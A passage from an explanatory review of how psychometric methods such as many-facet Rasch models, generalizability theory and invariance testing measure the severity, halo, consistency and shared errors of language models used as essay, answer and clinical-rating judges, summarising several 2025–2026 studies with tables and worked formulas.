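On SciEntsBank, estimated ability (θ) ranged from −1.12 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which got 20% of the labels right, to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B, which got 55% right. Ranking the models by θ gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, as expected with a Rasch model when every grader marks every answer. Ability also depended on the material. OpenChat-3.5 came eighth on SciEntsBank but first on Beetle, so θ is not a measure of general grading skill, and an auditor can't assume that an estimate from one dataset applies to another.

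Cong and colleagues used the difficulty estimates to sort the answers into five bins from easiest to hardest. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B had similar overall accuracy on SciEntsBank, 55% and 51%, but in the hardest bin they graded 16.6% and 4.1% of answers correctly. Some of this drop is expected, because an answer counts as hard when these same models grade it incorrectly. As difficulty rose, the models also increasingly called answers "partially correct" regardless of the experts' grades. Harder answers tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer, although the correlations were modest (about 0.3 at most).

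The ability estimates are much more reliable than the difficulty estimates. When the researchers randomly split the answers in half and estimated the graders' abilities from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation above 0.99. When they split the graders instead, the two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of about 0.79, because each estimate was then based on only eight or nine gradings. A wrong expert label would also make an easy answer look hard.

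This set-up is a poor way to look for bias against writers. It records only whether each grading was right, so it loses the direction of the errors. A judge might misgrade 10% of each group's answers, always too generously for first-language writers and always too harshly for second-language writers, and still look equally accurate for both. An ordinary DIF test would also compare groups of judges, such as models from different companies, rather than groups of writers. It needs hundreds of examinees per group, and there are only 17 in total.

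### What one judge's verdicts can't show

Treating answers as examinees and rubric lines as items requires less data, because some common statistics can then be computed with only one judge and no known correct verdicts. One is internal consistency, which measures how consistently a test's items rank the examinees. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) asked whether this statistic reveals anything about the judge.

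Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with a checklist of ten elements. Each answer contained a random subset of the elements, and a sentence making a different claim on the same topic often replaced a missing one. The correct verdict on each element, called the *gold label*, was therefore known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which elements were present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

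The coefficient is called KR-20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²)

K is the number of elements, p is the share of answers that contain a given element, and s² is the variance of the answers' totals. By the gold labels, each element is present in about 55% of the answers, so the sum of p(1 − p) over ten elements is about 2.47. The totals have a standard deviation of 2.16, so s² is 4.67, and the formula gives about 0.52. The exact figures are 0.5231 for the gold labels and 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts. A judge that made no mistakes would reproduce the gold labels and also get 0.52, so the figure does not show that this judge is mediocre.

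KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ. If every answer has the same chance of containing each element, the totals vary only by luck, s² is about equal to the sum, and KR-20 is about zero however good the judge is. In Zhu's simulation, with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had a 50% chance of containing each element, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. KR-20 was almost the same with a 10% error rate (0.451) as with a 20% error rate and a more varied set of answers (0.457).

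Judge errors can raise the coefficient. Adding random errors to the gold labels at the judge's actual rates would have lowered it to about 0.47. But the judge's errors were concentrated in particular questions and answers, which made the elements look more consistent and brought the coefficient back up to 0.52. The close match with the gold labels was therefore partly a coincidence.

When a single judge scores every letter under a single prompt, the judge and prompt are constant, so the scores alone can't separate bias from the quality of the letters. If the judge takes one point off every letter, the scores look just as they would if a fair judge had marked letters that were one point worse. If it takes a point off only second-language writers' letters, the scores look as if those writers wrote worse letters. Scoring more letters with the same judge and prompt wouldn't help. A second judge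 or prompt wording would show where the two disagree, though not which is right, and gold labels on some of the letters would show the errors directly. Brennan makes the general point that if an investigator treats every condition of measurement as fixed, the error is zero by definition.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, vary the prompt and treat the versions as the items: the original and others with typos, extra line breaks or paraphrased wording. Zhu objects that they still take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, even though reliability also depends on how much the answers vary in quality.

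### The gold-label check

Zhu recommends computing every statistic on the gold labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. The table shows four statistics computed both ways, using five elements as the pass mark for any that need a pass mark.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
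| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |

Only the last row measures how often the judge is right. Φ(λ) lies between 0 and 1, but it is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail decision would match the result on a much larger pool of possible checklist elements, so it counts the choice of these ten elements as a source of error. Both statistics are lower for the flawless verdicts than for the judge's.

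Zhu proposes that anyone who publishes such figures should report:

- the number of answers, questions and checklist elements, the spread of the gold totals and the average correlation between elements;
- each coefficient next to its value on the gold labels;
- Φ(λ) as a dependability coefficient, without comparing it to an accuracy;
- how often the judge accepts absent elements and rejects present ones, overall and for each line of the checklist.

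The error rates are the most useful part for an audit. This judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. An auditor looking for bias would need the same rates for each group of writers. The figures come from one judge and artificial answers, and they leave out the 30 answers without usable verdicts. Counting those as errors would lower the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions from 92.8% to 79.5%. The argument about the coefficients doesn't depend on how good the judge is.

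### Judges are few and related

Human testing usually assumes a large supply of raters. Brennan treats the pool of possible raters as nearly infinite and the raters in a study as a random sample from it, so the results can be generalized to other raters. AI judges don't fit this assumption well. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard were built on very few base models, and they consider it an open question what a representative sample would be. It is safer to treat an audit's results as applying only to the judges it tested.

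Judges also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority of 100 human labels counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

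n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. This gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. An auditor who averaged the nine judges and treated their errors as independent would report a margin of error about half its true size.

All nine judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hard pairs explain only a little of this. Kohli simulated judges that erred independently but more often on pairs that people disagreed about, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different companies and about 0.44 between judges from the same company, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5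 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature (the randomness of the output) barely changed the result.

People did better, with labels equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the judges. But Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing ten labels at random from the pooled labels for each pair. This removes the effect of any tendency for particular people to make the same mistakes, so the real gap may be smaller.

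Newer judges show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text. For 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded rubrics, the language models gave the same wrong score in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. Some of the 84 may not be real errors, because human raters disagreed on most of those that had several ratings. The study can't determine how much of the overlap comes from shared training, but it documents one link. The training code for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples, and one of the three language models is a sibling of that model.

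Shared errors can hide bias when auditors use a panel of judges as the standard for a single judge. Suppose all nine judges have learned to score the phrasing of first-language writers higher. Their average scores for second-language letters would also be too low, and an auditor who matched letters on that average would find little or no bias in any of the judges.

### Judges can mark the same work again

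In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 essays in Portuguese and 11 of them score 1,400 essays in English. Each judge scored each essay it was given at least three times. Human raters could hardly do that much scoring, and they would remember essays they had already seen.

Repeated scores show how stable a judge is, but averaging them doesn't remove a bias that is present every time. In a pilot by Zhu, a judge marked 20 answers twice and gave identical scores, so its consistency across runs was 1. A judge that failed every second-language writer both times would also have a consistency of 1. Changing something between runs is more informative. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can reorder a test's answer options and see the effect on the same model. An auditor could likewise reword a letter without changing its argument and have the same judge mark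 both versions.

This works only while the judge is available. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had marked the Portuguese essays, so Sunkavalli's English results cover 11 judges.

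## How much do judges differ in severity, halo and stability?

Psychometricians distinguish several kinds of error in how human examiners score. *Severity* is a tendency to give low scores for work of a given quality, and it can drift over time. *Halo* is a general impression that makes an examiner's scores on separate traits more alike than the work warrants. *Central tendency* is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. Researchers have looked for all of these in AI judges, and differences in severity are the largest and best documented.

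### The many-facet Rasch model

The pass-or-fail version of this model subtracts a judge's severity from the quality of the work. The version for graded scores does the same for each step up the scale:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the judge gives a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of a score one point lower. θ, δ and α are quality, difficulty and severity, as before. τ_k is the *threshold* for score k, which allows some steps, such as the step from 4 to 5, to be harder than others. All four parameters are in logits.

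One extra logit of severity multiplies the odds of each score against the score below it by 0.37. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5 with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a letter's quality is one logit above the difficulty of the line. A judge with a severity of 0 gives this letter 3.9 on average, and a 4 or 5 in 68% of cases, while a judge with a severity of 1 gives it 3.0 on average, and a 4 or 5 in 30%. The effect is smaller near the ends of the scale. If the letter's quality is three logits above the difficulty, the same extra logit lowers the average only from 4.8 to 4.5.

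Adding one logit to every letter's quality and every judge's severity would leave the formula's result unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, such as the average judge or a human score. The judges also have to mark some of the same letters. If one group marks only letters that nobody else marks, the analyst can't tell whether those judges are harsh or those letters are weak. This problem is common with human judges but easy to avoid with AI judges, because they can all mark every letter.

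The model was made for human raters, but little in it depends on the rater being human. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that frameworks for evaluating automated scoring already treat the machine as one more rater. Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful for both people and machines. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard version assumes all raters are equally consistent, and that common versions assume a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they see the work. The assumption about order probably suits AI judges better than people, since each call to a judge can start afresh. But equal consistency is a poor assumption for AI judges. In Sunkavalli's audit, the random variation in scores differed between judges by a factor of about six.

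### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The 1,400 English essays came from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had marked every essay. The study took 110,571 calls to the judges and cost about $460.

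The table shows six of the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and harshest judges were 219 points apart, or 2.7 logits. That is about 44 points per competency, more than one 40-point step of the rubric. Yet all twelve judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't show how severe a judge is, because subtracting 189 points from every essay's score leaves it unchanged.

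The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from essay-correction websites, with no record of who gave them. Those scores may have been generous, so it is uncertain how harsh the judges were in absolute terms, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human scores.

The English essays allow a better comparison. The two trained human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range on each of the four sets of essays, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the range. Eleven judges tend to spread out more than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were 8 to 15 times as large. All eleven judges were harsher than the human raters on all four sets, but the human raters had trained on the scoring scheme, while the judges had only a written rubric. On some sets, the judges' severity also changed with the quality of the essay.

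The many-facet model fitted these data poorly. Each judge's scores on the five competencies were more strongly correlated than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only to describe the data and checked every conclusion about severity against the raw averages, which ranked the judges in the same order as the model.

### How much of a score comes from the judge?

Generalizability theory measures differences between judges by splitting the variance of the scores by source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes its two stages. A *G study* estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, and a *D study* uses these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters, tasks or repetitions.

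In Sunkavalli's G study of the Portuguese essays, the variance was made up as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay questions | 836 | 3.5% |
| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Severity that depends on the question | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
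| The same judge scoring the same essay differently | 1,877 | 7.8% |

If the user will only ever use one judge, the only error this method can count is the last row. The reliability of an average over k calls is then

φ(k) = V_essay / (V_essay + V_repeat / k)

The variances in the table give a φ of 0.88 for one call (13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877)) and 0.96 for three. Using each judge's own variance, Sunkavalli found that nine judges reached 0.80 with one call and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting, and one judge always gave the same score when the temperature was zero.

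These figures are high because they include the judge's severity, and its extra leniency or harshness on particular essays, as part of the essay's quality. If any judge in the panel could equally well have marked the essay, both are errors, and the same variances give much lower reliabilities. Severity, however, is an error only when the score itself matters. It cancels out when the same judges mark every essay and the user only wants to rank essays on the same question.

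| Scores averaged for each essay | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for the score itself |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One judge, three calls | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Three judges, one call each | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Three calls to one judge cost about as much as one call to each of three similarly priced judges but improve reliability far less. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same pattern in simulated scores for 120 short texts by learners of English. Repeated runs of a single model and prompt agreed closely, with a coefficient of about 0.93. When Kishore counted the choice of model and prompt as a source of error, the reliability of one score for ranking was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances behind these figures, so they illustrate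 the method and don't describe any real model.

The shares also depend on how the essays were chosen. Sunkavalli drew the Portuguese essays separately from different levels of human score, and thinks simple random sampling would probably have given the essays a larger share of the variance and the judges a smaller one. In generalizability theory, errors that all the judges share also count as part of the essay's quality. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated judges, and none of the checks on reliability or overall agreement revealed it. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between machine and human scores with text length.

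A reliable judge can still be inaccurate. Sunkavalli averaged three calls to each judge on the English essays, then compared the judge's typical error with the typical difference between the two trained raters. The best judge's error was slightly smaller than the raters' difference on one set (2.63 points against 2.74) and larger on the other three, including one where it was almost twice as large (3.54 against 1.88).

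### Severity in other kinds of scoring

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared the scores that ten language models and two certified human raters gave to 120 texts by American college students learning Chinese. For overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 6, severity ranged from −0.81 logits for one human rater, who gave an average score of 3.9, to +1.25 for Gemini 2.0, which gave an average of 2.5. The two human raters differed by 0.6 logits. The study included only 30 students, and the published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns against using the results to rank the models. In a related study by Song and colleagues, which used seven of these models, the human raters were more reliable overall than the models, and combining human and model scores improved reliability.

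AI judges can be harsher or more lenient than people. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) compared how three people, GPT-4 and an older machine-learning system rated science teachers' written comments on classroom videos. Each rater marked whether a comment showed the relevant skill. GPT-4 was the most lenient of the five and the older system the strictest.

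GPT-4 was about 1.2 logits more lenient than the human raters when the teachers had to analyse pupils' ideas, but about 6 logits more lenient when they had to evaluate how the teacher in the video responded, which takes more interpretation. On the second task, a comment with an even chance of passing with a human rater would pass with GPT-4 more than 99% of the time. Judges with similar overall severity can still differ on individual traits. *Judging the Judges*, a paper for AERA's 2026 meeting, describes a model that matched a human expert's overall severity on school essays but was more lenient about ideas and harsher about language conventions.

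The largest rater effect comes from a clinical study, *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026). It used 189 interviews with people who had also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", each of which estimated every participant's questionnaire score. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in the summed symptom scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%.

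Lin's results also show how severity affects who is flagged at a cut-off. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking people who screened positive on the questionnaire above people who didn't. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. The main results were similar in 86 new interviews.

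Lin's figures are probably a poor guide to what the strongest models would do. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. Some of the instructions differed in substance as well as wording. No clinicians rated the interviews, so we don't know whether people would have agreed any better. An interview may also never touch on some of the symptoms being rated, whereas an essay contains everything its reader is supposed to judge.

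### Rankings and pass marks

Severity does the most harm when a score has to reach a fixed pass mark. Of all the Portuguese essays, 56% passed with the human markers but failed with Nova Lite at a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. For one set of English essays, Sunkavalli used the second trained rater as the standard and a pass mark of 4 out of 6. The judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the first trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

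Sunkavalli also expected severity to distort leaderboards that rank judges by how well they agree with people. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale. Chance could produce reversals of up to 0.107, so the test could not have detected smaller ones, and small effects remain possible.

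Whether severity distorts a ranking of pupils or chatbots depends on which judge marks which work. If one judge marks everything and is equally harsh throughout, the order stays the same. If a judge that is one logit harsher marks half of a class's letters, many of those letters will rank below equally good ones from the other half. The same problem arises when a developer compares this month's chatbot with last month's and the judge has changed in between.

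### Halo

Suppose an essay has a strong argument and poor spelling. A judge with a halo might give it a middling mark for both, or raise the spelling mark because the argument is strong. High correlations between trait scores don't prove that a judge has a halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used the many-facet model to predict every score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the trait, and then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across traits. If a judge's score for grammar is higher than predicted whenever its score for argument is, the judge probably has a halo.

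On the Portuguese essays, these leftover correlations averaged 0.26 across the judges. They averaged 0.15 for trained human raters on two sets of English essays, so the judges seemed to have more halo than people. But the difference exceeded the margin set in advance by only 0.016, and the judges and human raters scored different essays, in different languages and on different traits.

When Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same traits on the same English essays as the people, the result reversed. On one set, the judges' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

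The second comparison is better but doesn't settle the question either. The same people had correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores without the judges'. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from all the scores in the analysis. The joint analysis had eleven judges and two people, so the estimate mostly followed the judges, and any general impression that only the two people shared looked like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question open and admits that the second check might never have happened if the first comparison had clearly failed to show more halo in the judges.

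Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced halo in a small test of six of the cheaper judges. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This result doesn't depend on how the judges' halo compares with people's.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

The many-facet model can describe central tendency if each rater gets its own thresholds. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds, so only exceptionally good work gets the top score and only exceptionally bad work gets the lowest.

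*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested how models score the clock-drawing test, in which patients draw a clock face and clinicians score it from 0 (unrecognizable) to 5 (accurate). The sample had about 100 drawings for each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0. Of the 100 that should have scored 5, it gave a 4 to 60 and a 5 to only 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet avoided the ends of the scale even more.

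Zhang and colleagues then showed 30 scored examples to GPT-5, five for each score. The share of perfect drawings that got a 5 rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of the worst drawings that got a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. They also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case these made the model cautious, but its scores got worse.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because any error on a drawing that deserves a 5 has to be downwards. A better test is to compare GPT-5 with an image model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same kind of drawings. GPT-5 moved 34.0% of drawings towards the middle of the scale, against 25.6% for the trained model, which is a real but much smaller difference. The practical harm also depends on the cut-off for possible impairment. The study sets it at a score of 3 or less, so scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 doesn't change the screening result.

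Not all judges show central tendency. Jiao and colleagues found no clear sign of it in the ten models they tested, though the two human raters showed a little in their overall scores.

### When the judge changes

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. In all five pairs, the two models differed in severity by more than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
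|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see its average score fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Updates did not shift scores in a consistent direction, and two successive updates to Sonnet had opposite effects. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed to these shifts.

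Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction of silent changes, in which severity would shift but agreement would stay the same. A user who tracked agreement would therefore have had some warning. But a fall in agreement doesn't show whether the new judge is harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

### What calibration can fix

The simplest remedy is to have people mark some *anchor essays*, calculate how far the judge's scores differ from theirs on average, and subtract that difference from all the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tested this on essays not used for calibration. The typical error, averaged over the judges, was 191 points without calibration. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line, which can also stretch or compress the judge's scale, reduced it to 154. A more flexible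 method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted the quirks of the anchor essays too closely.

Ten essays therefore provide most of the benefit, but the benefit is limited because most of the error isn't severity. Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, had a typical error of 243 points, of which 189 appears to be severity. Because errors of this kind add as squares, removing the severity leaves √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points.

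At the pass mark of 600, calibrating Nova Lite with 100 anchor essays reduced its wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10%. Its wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so it still got 26% of the essays wrong by the human standard. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the judges should make pass-fail decisions unassisted.

Users can also detect a change in a judge by scoring the same anchor essays with the old and new versions and testing whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. The change in score had a standard deviation across essays of up to about 100 points, so the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of up to 22 points. That is small enough to make a 133-point shift obvious, but detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. Calibrating each version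 separately on 100 essays removed almost all of the false 133-point fall.

Calibration had much the same effect on Lin's depression raters. Lin used questionnaire results for 40 participants to reset each rater's cut-off so that the rater flagged the right share of people. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters would disagree about a participant fell from 40% to 20%. The raters still disagreed because they ranked people differently. Even when Lin used all the questionnaire results to make every rater flag the same number of people, two raters typically made different decisions about 18% of the participants. Calibration didn't always carry over to new interviews. When Lin subtracted the raters' average errors on the first interviews from their scores on the new ones, the median rater flagged 23% of participants, although 34% had screened positive.

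The errors that language models still make once severity is corrected for are hard to predict from what people find difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one many-facet model to eight people's scores for 1,600 news summaries and another to the scores of 17 small language models. The quality estimates from the three expert raters and the seven larger language models correlated at 0.69. The paper then measured how far the scores for each trait of each summary were from the many-facet models' predictions. On this measure, people and language models correlated at only 0.09. The language models' scores were most erratic for factual consistency with the article, whereas people's were most erratic for coherence. A company that sends human reviewers only the cases people find difficult will miss many of the cases where its judge is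 erratic.

### The human yardstick has severity too

Calibrating an AI judge against human scores also makes it as severe as the people who gave them. If one teacher marks all the anchor essays and is a logit harsher than her colleagues, the calibrated judge will match her scores on average and mark every pupil more harshly than her colleagues would.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) looked for such differences in data that OpenAI had collected for research on training models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries on four qualities, from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers. The raters agreed only moderately, partly because so many scores were at the top of the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were fairly severe. One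 of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

Correcting for these differences changed the ranking. The T5 model had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback came first, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including Rater 10, had marked many of the summaries from one of these two models.

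The new order is less certain than the differences between the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate a joint version of the model, so they fitted it separately for each source, and the separate fits may not share a zero point. Many summaries also had only one rater. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept.

A safer design has several people mark the same anchor essays and uses the many-facet model to estimate the score a rater of average severity would give. Psychometricians call this score a *fair average*. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses fair averages from 12 raters as the reference scores for learners' essays. In the example with the five-point scale, the harsher rater gives the letter 3.0 on average, and the letter's fair average is 3.9 if the typical rater has a severity of 0. The correction can't remove severity that all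 the raters share, because the average rater has it too.

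## Does a score mean the same thing across judges, prompts and versions?

Subtracting a judge's average error makes its scores comparable with another judge's only if the two sets of scores differ by a constant. One judge may also spread its scores more widely or reward different things. Psychometricians check for these differences by testing measurement invariance in levels, each of which allows a stronger comparison than the one before.

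### Levels of invariance

The levels come from factor analysis, which treats a score as a straight-line function of quality:

x = ν_g + λ_g·θ + e

Here x is the score on one line of a rubric, θ is the quality of the work, and g is the group, which in this section is a judge, a prompt wording or a version of a model. The *intercept* ν is the average score for work whose quality is zero, the *loading* λ is the rise in the score for each unit of quality, and e is random error. In the pass-or-fail models, difficulty corresponds roughly to the intercept, and the slope corresponds to the loading.

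| Level | What has to be the same for both judges | What a user can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which lines measure which qualities | The kinds of quality being scored, but no numbers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Gaps between pieces of work |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages, and scores against a pass mark |
| Residual | The amount of random error as well | The precision of the scores |

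Suppose judge A has an intercept of 1.0, judge B has an intercept of 0.2, and both have a loading of 0.5. Three letters have qualities of 2, 4 and 6. Ignoring random error, A gives them 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, and B gives them 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2. The rankings and the gaps between letters are the same, but A's average is 3.0 and B's is 2.2. If A marks one class and B marks another, the class averages can't be compared directly. A class that averages 2.7 with B has written better letters than a class that averages 3.0 with A, because A would have given B's class an average of 3.5.

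If B's loading were 0.25, B would still rank the letters in the same order, but a one-point gap in its scores would represent four units of quality instead of two.

The usual test fits a series of increasingly strict models and checks how much worse each one fits. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which used language models to simulate people answering questionnaires, compared simulated men with simulated women. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.954 when it required the groups to share only the same structure and 0.953 when it also required equal loadings. The index fell to 0.932 when equal intercepts were added and 0.931 when equal error was added. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than 0.01 is a failure, so the test failed when equal intercepts were added. A difference between the two groups' average scores might therefore come from the questions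 rather than the trait.

Auditors of judges have an advantage here because two judges can mark the same letters, so a shift in scores on every line must come from the judges rather than from a real difference in quality. However, an auditor needs scores on several lines to check the structure, and many judges return only one overall score.

### Do the lines of a rubric measure different things?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) checked the structure of scores on Arena-Hard Auto. This benchmark ranks chatbots on 500 difficult questions by having a judge compare each chatbot's answers with a baseline model's. Four judges scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

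Most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so the five scores contained little more information than one. As with halo in essay scores, part of the overlap may be real, because chatbots that are better in one way tend to be better in others.

Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict each judge's overall verdicts from its own five scores, allowing for curves and interactions between the criteria.

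| Judge | Variation in verdicts that its own criteria don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of the unexplained variation may be harmless. The prompt included an instruction to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question, but the prediction used the same weights for every question, so even a judge that followed the instruction perfectly would have some unexplained verdicts. This difference is unlikely to account for nine-tenths of the variation, though. All four judges are old or small, and stronger ones may follow a rubric more closely.

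The benchmark converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in these ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ratings hide the uncertainty in the verdicts. Averaging hundreds of verdicts should remove random error, so some of the improvement in fit is legitimate. But if a confident tone raises all five of a judge's scores, it will raise the ratings too, and the fit will still look almost perfect.

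When the judges scored one criterion at a time, the raw scores changed a lot but the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same. A user could have compared the rankings from the two procedures, but not the average scores.

### Nine models on a scale built for people

Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hateful comments is the most detailed test of whether a scale made for people works for models. The scale comes from a collection of 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people. The scale's ten questions range from a comment's general sentiment, through whether it is insulting or dehumanizing, to whether it calls for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from people's answers and another from those of nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

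The two scales put the 5,990 comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Questions about respect, insults and attacks had similar spacing on both scales, but the models agreed that a comment was dehumanizing, violent or genocidal only at a much higher level of hatefulness than people did. About 65% of people called a comment that used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models. For a comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of both groups called it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of the models said it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the most severe questions more literally.

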